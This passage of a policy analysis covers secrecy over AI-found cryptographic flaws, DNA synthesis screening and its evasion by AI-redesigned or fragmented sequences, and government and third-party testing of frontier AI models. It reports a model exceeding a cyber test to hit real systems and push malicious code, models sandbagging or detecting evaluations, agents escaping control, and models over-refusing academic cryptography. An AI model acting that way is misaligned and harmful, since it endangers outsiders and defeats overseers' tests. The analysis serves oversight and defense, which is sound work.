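The cryptography case is harder because the discovery already exists. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Those talks had been going on since the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

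The public learned of the discoveries on December 2, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a warning with two other US bodies but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but refused to name the algorithms. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the agency had learned of it through classified channels.

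It is less clear on whose authority the companies paused their research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant results first, but Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputes such accounts and says it works with the companies to protect them from foreign spies. Both accounts could be partly true, since VandeHei reports that officials feared China might steal the work.

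Parts of the secret soon came out. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred the likely family of algorithms from the ones the NSA had told operators to remove. The security expert Bruce Schneier reported a tip that pointed the same way. This is Szilard's dilemma again, because attackers can learn where to look from the instructions given to defenders.

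### What secrecy achieves when AI can find the result again

Secrecy works best when a discovery depends on a rare insight. An AI model that can find a weakness once can probably find it again, and so can a rival's similarly capable model. The two companies' separate discoveries are evidence of this, even if the companies did not find exactly the same flaws. A rival that has heard of a discovery also knows the search is worth funding.

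Secrecy can still provide time. Suppose attackers need *R* months to rediscover a weakness and defenders need *F* months to replace the affected systems. If *F* is larger than *R*, the systems are exposed for *F* − *R* months. Secrecy increases *R*, but it can also increase *F*, because defenders who don't know what is wrong may work slowly or fix the wrong systems first. Secrecy therefore shortens the exposure only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

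One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, about 49 months after the December warning. If secrecy gains those three months, it does more harm than good once it slows the 49-month migration by more than about 6 per cent. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag by up to seven months in cyber capabilities, and a gain of that length would raise the limit to about 14 per cent.

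These lags describe general ability, and a particular result may take much longer to reproduce. It may also need a lot of computing power, which would keep it from criminals for longer than from states. Whitehouse expects the threat to remain "the domain of national security". Secrecy helps defenders more if they can move fast. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, so a delay of a few months could cover much of the time they are exposed, but it would do little for an organization that needs until 2030.

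Defenders also had an unusual advantage because they could start installing an existing replacement, post-quantum cryptography, without knowing what was wrong with the old kind. Whitehouse said the replacement already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Flu researchers who wanted to watch for dangerous strains had no substitute for the missing details. Even so, Soghoian worries that the vague warning will push organizations into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can knock important systems offline.

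Each month that a defender delays also adds to what adversaries can eventually read. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. Keeping the weakness secret does not protect messages they have already stored.

If AI can rediscover withheld findings, governments may try to restrict the research as well as the results, as the NSA's proposed rules would. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that testing cryptography strengthens it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). These objections are strong where researchers can improve an existing defense by attacking it, but weaker for a pathogen with no vaccine, where more research may produce only more ways to do harm.

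Restricting the search can also hinder people designing the defense. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) reports that frontier models have begun refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic cryptography. Anthropic expects its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models. That share is small partly because few users are cryptographers. The company concedes that the safeguards may block some work on new cryptographic designs.

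## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Even if a dangerous genetic sequence becomes public, a person who wants to use it still needs the physical DNA. Bostrom proposed having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

Laboratories order DNA online from commercial suppliers, many of which check both the customer and the sequence before shipping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that synthesis is the natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule, however the design was produced. Outside the nuclear field, screening is probably the best-developed example of limiting access to a material that also has many harmless uses. It has an international standard, competing software products that researchers have tried to fool, and, since November 2026, a US policy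 with penalties.

### What happens to an order

The supplier first checks who the customer is. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares guidance from the US government, the British government, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (the main industry group) and the standards body ISO. All four call for identity checks on every customer and closer checks on anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

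IBBIS, a nonprofit in Geneva, has created forms for screening customers who order synthetic DNA. Every new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, shipping address and institution. The provider's staff then check government watchlists, confirm whether the email address matches the institution, and look up the shipping address on a map. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they also ask for stronger proof of identity, such as a video call or an official document. In addition, they ask for evidence of past research, a description of the intended use and, where possible, a biosafety officer's signature.

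Each of these checks is hard to apply in some cases. Customers often describe their intended use only as "research purposes". Scientists at well-established universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, and some reputable laboratories have no formal approval process. The customer may also be a reseller rather than the final user, and the supplier may not know this unless the reseller says so.

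Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. The usual rule, according to *Beyond sequence similarity*, is to flag an order if its best match is a known sequence of concern and otherwise clear it. Screening companies do not fully agree on what to flag. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, ran 1.1 million test sequences through four systems, which agreed on more than 80 per cent of them. The team then worked with experts on rules for settling the rest.

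Comparing orders with a list of hazards raises a secrecy problem, because the list could guide an attacker and an order may be a trade secret. In 2022, the SecureDNA Foundation launched a system that compares the two in scrambled form, with the scrambling key divided among several servers. Its protections still rely partly on TLS, the ordinary encryption for web connections. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) concludes that if TLS failed, orders would stay secret but the system's other security guarantees would not hold.

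A person reviews any order the software flags. This is hard even for trained scientists, since an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. If doubts remain, the supplier should refuse the order and, where appropriate, report it, because otherwise the customer can try another company. Governments then investigate whether the customer meant harm. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) describes this division of labor.

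### Minimum lengths and false alarms

Screening rules apply only above a minimum length, measured in nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. The US framework of 2024 set the minimum at 200 nucleotides and was due to lower it to 50 in October 2026. The policy that replaced it and the ISO standard both use 50. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the ISO standard leaves out RNA, the genetic material of many dangerous viruses.

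Screening rules set a minimum length because the shorter a piece of DNA is, the harder it is to tell whether it comes from a dangerous organism or a harmless relative. There are 4⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 nucleotides, or about 10³⁰, so an exact match rarely happens by chance. But dangerous organisms share many stretches of DNA with harmless relatives, and software has to accept approximate matches to catch altered sequences.

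If the minimum length for screening is high, someone could order a gene in pieces too short for the rule to cover and then join them. Lowering the minimum makes this more laborious, but it also gives reviewers more harmless pieces to examine. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers would also have had to look for short sequences that could be joined into a dangerous longer one. A company can feasibly do this within its own records, but it is much harder when the pieces come from several companies, since each sees only its own orders.

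Simple screening methods often raise false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for similarity searches, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly indicated a sequence of concern. Even with much better software, most alarms would be false because malicious orders are rare, and the same is true of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year and one is malicious. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless orders, staff have to review about 1,000 of them to find the malicious one.

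A false alarm does far less harm here than in the Panopticon, because an innocent customer only has to answer some questions and wait. A supplier can therefore set a low threshold for flagging orders, as long as it can afford the reviewers and its customers do not leave for a less careful competitor.

### Proteins that AI has redesigned

A gene is the instruction for a protein, and AI design tools can propose a protein that has a different sequence from the original but folds into much the same shape. The new protein might do the same thing as the original, but screening software that looks for similar sequences could miss it.

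*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four screening systems could detect proteins of concern that had been redesigned with AI tools. The researchers did this on computers, without making any dangerous proteins. The first results were poor. Jacob Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the systems, told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that he had entered 10,000 AI-modified versions of one toxin and the software had caught almost none. The researchers and the software makers then developed a patch, after which the systems flagged 97 per cent of the redesigned proteins.

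The team published only after the companies had begun using the patch. It also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper and let IBBIS decide who may see them. This avoided much of Szilard's dilemma, because only a few organizations make screening software and several of them had people on the team. The researchers could therefore warn most of the defenders privately, and the defenders could fix the problem with a software update, neither of which was possible with the bird flu papers.

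Later work makes the result look somewhat less alarming. In a laboratory study with harmless proteins, researchers found evidence that current AI tools may not be good enough to change a protein enough to escape the patched software while keeping it functional. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested whether cutting up the redesigned sequences would hide them. They divided 5,505 sequences into roughly 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides and submitted all the fragments of each sequence as one order.

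Two of the four patched systems worked reliably down to about 50 nucleotides. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers scored each system with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 for perfect sorting and about 0 for guessing. At 50 nucleotides the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so how well a supplier screens orders still depends a good deal on which product it buys.

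The test covered fragments that arrive together at a single supplier, so its results apply less to someone who splits an order among several. It also covered only redesigns of known proteins. Wittmann and colleagues expect existing screening software to become ineffective if AI tools become able to design working proteins that bear little resemblance to anything in nature. The alternative would be software that predicts what a sequence does, but no version is ready for use on real orders yet. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes Google DeepMind's demonstration that AI tools can put a hidden watermark in the proteins they design. The watermark could help a supplier recognize AI designs, but it would not stop an attacker who used a tool without it.

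### The law in late 2026

Most countries still have no law that requires suppliers to screen every order. Export controls are the main means of enforcement, and more than 50 countries have rules that make some screening necessary. But Beal and Alexanian point out that a supplier faces a penalty only if regulators find that it sent dangerous DNA or RNA abroad without the right license. A sale to a dangerous customer in the same country may not break any export rule.

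| | Screening duty | Who checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from approved suppliers; phased in by October 2027 | The standards agency NIST tests screening systems; health and agriculture departments list suppliers | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, liability for fraud |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance, with no general legal duty | No compulsory audit of screening | Export and pathogen-licensing law only |
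| European Union | The Commission has proposed a duty in a biotechnology bill | National authorities, under export law | National penalties under export law |
| China | General biosecurity law, with registration of listed equipment and biological agents | Government departments | Fines and confiscation |

The United States issued its DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in a presidential order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that suppliers seeking approval must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a system that NIST has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also send test orders to check whether suppliers catch them. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for their own compliance.

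The penalties fall mainly on the institutions that receive federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to police their own purchases. The policy does not cover people who take no federal money, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that they carry out about 25 per cent of human-pathogen research in the United States. Nor does it cover an attacker working alone at home, who would face the same checks only if the supplier chose to apply them to everybody.

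Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the private market. They have unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a law, because those that screen currently have to compete with those that save money by not screening.

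Britain's guidance is stricter than the 2024 American framework in one respect, because it asks people who order sequences of concern for government identity documents. Carter and colleagues expect later revisions to lead toward certification or licensing. ARI (2026) noted in January that the European Commission had put screening into a biotechnology bill, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. France already has its own controls on particular genes and sequence lengths.

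China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers of equipment and biological agents on a government control list to register them, and bars individuals from buying or owning them at all. This resembles Bostrom's idea of licensing, but how much it restricts DNA synthesis depends on what the list contains. The law itself does not set out a procedure for screening DNA orders.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. Foreign suppliers that want to sell to federally funded laboratories will have to meet the US standard. That standard would not affect a supplier with no such customers.

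### Suppliers and machines outside the system

The gene synthesis consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. An attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so the share of companies that screen is more informative than the share of capacity. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030 more than 80 per cent of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers should recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Even if the world reached both goals, a patient attacker could look for the remaining suppliers that don't screen or that miss sequences of concern.

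Suppliers publish little about the cost of screening an order. Much of that cost is staff time, so a flagged order that takes several emails and a video call costs far more than a routine order that the software clears. Carter and colleagues cite a study in which AI models with access to publication and sanctions databases checked customers as accurately as human experts at about a tenth of the cost. Cheaper checks would help small suppliers most, because they spread the cost of trained staff over fewer orders.

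Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, are the opposite of the arrangement that Bostrom proposed. The new US policy tries to keep them under a supplier's control by requiring each machine to refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. This works only if owners cannot alter the machine, and the requirement applies only to new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, explains that manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back older machines but are not required to. Older machines could therefore remain a gap in screening for years.

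NIST's capacity is another weak point, because it has about 11 months and no assured funding to write the standards, test the screening systems and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, because it is not a law.

### Which Type-1 dangers screening can address

Screening works best against a person with no scientific standing who wants to make a known virus and cannot get a sample. *ADAPT* describes recognizing known viral sequences as a largely solved problem, except for very short pieces. Bacteria are harder to screen for, mostly because scientists do not know what many of their genes do. Customer checks are also hardest to pass for someone with no institution, publications or biosafety officer.

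Screening is much weaker against a trained scientist with a plausible project. The scientist can pass the checks honestly, and the order may not reveal a later change of intentions. Many ways of altering an organism also start with a living sample and require little or no synthetic DNA. For this reason, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, calls screening only one of many tools. A government that wanted a biological weapon could also avoid screening by making its own DNA.

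The protection that screening gives also depends on how many people try to order dangerous DNA. If screening stops 97 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 95 per cent. If customer checks stopped nine out of ten of the remaining attempts, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since the 97 per cent comes from a test of software on one kind of sequence, but they show why several imperfect checks can be worth having. Reports to the police matter too, because a refused customer whom the police visit may not get a second try.

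An attacker who obtains the DNA also needs skill to turn it into a working pathogen, and many would fail at that stage. AI developers now test whether their models can supply that skill. If models came to supply it, fewer attackers would fail and screening would have to stop more of them. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals for the cases that screening misses. For a germ that kills billions after one release, even a 26 per cent chance of a successful order would be far too high. If someone found a way to make such a germ from ordinary kitchen ingredients, attackers would not need to order DNA, so screening could not stop them.

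## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Developers of frontier models test whether a model could give an attacker laboratory skills they lack, break into computer networks or automate AI research. Testing improves safety only if someone acts on the results, so companies and governments have tried to decide in advance how to respond to a given result.

### From a threat to a decision

The reasoning has five steps. In biology they might look like this:

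1. A threat model describes how the harm would happen. For example, a person without training uses an AI model to make a known virus.
2. A capability threshold states the level of ability at which extra safeguards or a halt are due, such as a large increase in that person's chance of success.
3. A test measures something related, such as how well the model answers virologists' questions about failed experiments.
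4. Someone judges whether the result means that the model has reached the threshold.
5. If it has, the developer makes the promised response, such as adding filters that block dangerous requests.

Developers use most tests to rule danger out, because they cannot measure the threat directly by asking volunteers to make smallpox. A model that cannot answer a virologist's routine questions probably cannot guide a novice through making a virus. But a model that answers them all might still be little help in a laboratory, so developers learn much less from a test once their models pass it. Anthropic has reached this point with its best task-based tests of automated research, according to a blog post on the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A developer in this position has to build a harder test, rely on other evidence, or assume the model is dangerous,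 as several companies did when they added biological safeguards in 2025.

The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes changes to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be reasonable, since companies wrote their first thresholds before any model came near them, but a company is not firmly bound by a threshold it can rewrite as its models approach it.

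Safeguards added in response to a test can also fail. According to the blog post, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons. During such a gap, a judgment that the model is safe because of its classifiers is partly wrong, even if the test was good.

### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

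An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. It is cheap enough to run on every version of a model and allows comparisons between models. Cybersecurity benchmarks can closely resemble real attacks, because breaking into a network is also done on a computer. In a typical "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Biology benchmarks are less realistic, because they can test whether a model knows how to keep cells alive but not whether a beginner could do it by following the model's advice.

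In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model or to defeat its safeguards. They can follow up a promising answer and change tactics, which a fixed test cannot do. A successful attempt shows that this is possible, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because other people might have succeeded, or the same people with more time. The results may also overstate the danger from novices, because an expert can spot and correct a model's mistakes.

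A human uplift trial gives some people access to a model, gives others only the internet, and compares how well the two groups do on a task. It comes closest to measuring what matters in the threat model, which is how much the AI adds to what people could have done without it. But these trials are slow and expensive, and they have to use a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

### A trial with 153 novices

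*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a real biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

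Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type used in gene therapy and not known to cause disease. The main question, registered beforehand, was how many people would complete the cell, DNA and virus tasks. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

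| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three middle tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 per cent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent | 1.25 (*P* = 0.059) |
| All three middle tasks, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A "typical" task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

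The trial found no significant difference on its main question. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the combined results of all five tasks, which produced the estimates in the last two rows. These are more precise, but the researchers had not planned them in advance. The estimated probability that AI helps with a typical task is about 85 per cent.

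The intervals are consistent with quite different conclusions. If 1,000 similar novices tried the three tasks with only the internet, about 66 would succeed, based on the rate in the trial. With AI, the pooled estimate implies about 87, with an interval from 45 to 155. AI would reduce the number who succeed at the low end of that interval and more than double it at the high end.

People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and those with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

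The result provides little information about the models of late 2026. The trial was too small given its actual success rates. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would need roughly 350 people in each group.

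The trial also used models from mid-2025, and better models would fix some of their failures. For example, choosing a DNA sequence is done on a computer, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer system for biologists that makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis. People are also becoming more skilled at using AI, but in the trial 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. The researchers warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

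The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, as an attacker would. But they had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions, whereas an attacker could take a year. Running a new trial for every model is also impractical. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model before this trial ended, and its results came out six months later.

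### The American executive order

Governments can also run tests, and they know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies do not. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks.

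The first was to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The second was to design a voluntary framework. Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

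The order states that this section does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for releasing a model that the NSA considers dangerous. Whether a model is covered also depends on a benchmark of cyber ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking might not qualify.

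The agencies had already begun this work. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the Commerce Department announced agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials pressed Meta to join OpenAI, Google and others in submitting models, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Three days later, officials went through it with companies.

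CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some details from people briefed on the White House meetings. The framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and logs record who uses them.

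Open models are excluded, which is a large gap because a review before release matters most for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards. Open models also trail closed ones by only months in cyber abilities.

The Next Web argues that although the framework is voluntary, its classified tests, undisclosed thresholds and 30-day preview together act as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI companies for money, also assess the standards. Some secrecy is defensible, since developers could train their models to do well on a published test, and hackers could learn from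 its contents. Those risks are a reason to hide the test questions, but not the definition of a covered model or the criteria for trusted partners.

In September the administration also signed an accord on "super intelligence" with six AI companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Like the framework, it depends on the companies remaining willing to take part.

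### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since 2023, also by agreement with developers. It has no general legal power to demand access to a model, but it publishes much more than the American agencies do. To test the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, it ran a capture-the-flag challenge 43 times with the model's cyber safeguards off. On August 4 it reported that the model had gone beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs in which this happened. Because AISI described the failure publicly, outsiders can learn from it, which they could not do if the result were classified.

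The European Union is the only one of the three that imposes a general legal duty to evaluate models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists four risks that developers should always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

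| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tester | Government agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | AISI | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation |
| Duty to take part | None | None | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Dangers covered | Cyber abilities, under the order | Several, including cyber and biology | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies |
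| Open-weight models | Excluded from the framework | AISI can test them after release | Covered if they carry systemic risk |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European duty applies to companies that would never volunteer, but it leaves most of the testing to the developer. Officials can demand documents and question the method, but they start from evidence the developer selected. The compute threshold is also only a rough guide to danger, because a small model trained on specialized biological data could fall below 10²⁵ FLOP and still be more useful to an attacker than a much larger chatbot.

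### How much an outside reviewer can confirm

Because developers do much of the testing, outsiders need a way to check their conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, with different amounts of access.

Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined that claim for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and ran no tests. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

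Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

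The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but not with much of the argument for it. This matters because a safety claim based on a model's limited ability becomes weaker with each more capable model, even if the developer does nothing wrong. Such a claim also depends on tests of ability, and Anthropic's best tests for automated research can no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

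METR had more access for its work on automated AI research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this review on November 5, almost four months after the date it assessed.

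METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. The concern is real, because publishing a developer's methods could speed up the race that the tests are meant to make safer. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, so the public has to trust METR about the hidden evidence but no longer has to trust Anthropic alone.

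Outside evaluators' access has continued to widen. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). But the company grants this access voluntarily and could presumably end it.

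Review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering test transcripts for METR in August, the company noticed a set that its own search had missed. The set contained a fourth case of a model breaking into a real system during a test. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

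### When a reassuring result is wrong

Tests can understate what a model can do. After release, millions of users look for better prompts, connect the model to other software and, if its weights are open, retrain it. Testers partly compensate by switching off safeguards, as AISI and Hong et al. did, and by giving the model tools. They can also train a copy of the model on the test task, which often brings out abilities that prompting misses. A safety margin has to cover whatever they still miss, and nobody knows how large it should be.

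A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. Anthropic argues that the risk is low partly because its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but its report lists as a limitation that this could be wrong. Training the model on the task helps with this problem too, because a model that keeps hiding an ability misses the reward for using it. But a developer can do this only for abilities it has thought to test.

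A model that recognizes a test can fake good conduct much more easily than ability. It cannot pretend to solve a hacking challenge that is beyond it, so a success is good evidence of ability. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about whether the newer models had better training or had noticed they were being evaluated. Better scores on the same test cannot show which explanation is right.

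More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognize, but they can also be more dangerous. Mythos 5 could affect outsiders because AISI had deliberately given it internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests. AISI no longer does this by default. Developers can also watch how models behave in everyday work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. But this shows only what a model does in the situations that happen to arise, which may not include a rare opportunity to cause a catastrophe.

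Tests just before release also come too late for some dangers. A developer may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and in that time the model could escape control or help to build a more dangerous successor. The American framework does little about this, because officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That timing makes sense for judging the product that customers will receive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the internal risk, which METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the chance that AI agents inside the companies might operate outside the companies' control. All four companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered a single month.

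Finally, a model's abilities can grow between one test and the next. Developers allow for this by setting early warning thresholds below the dangerous level. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every four months. If a developer tests every six months, the measure can rise by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests, so the threshold has to be set at roughly 35 per cent of the dangerous level. With monthly tests, it could be set at 84 per cent.

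This works only if growth is fairly steady, and Anthropic's report acknowledges that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Testing a model several times during training would catch some jumps earlier. An eight-week trial with 153 people cannot be repeated that often, so the quickest warnings will come from automated benchmarks, which are the tests furthest from what a real attacker would do.

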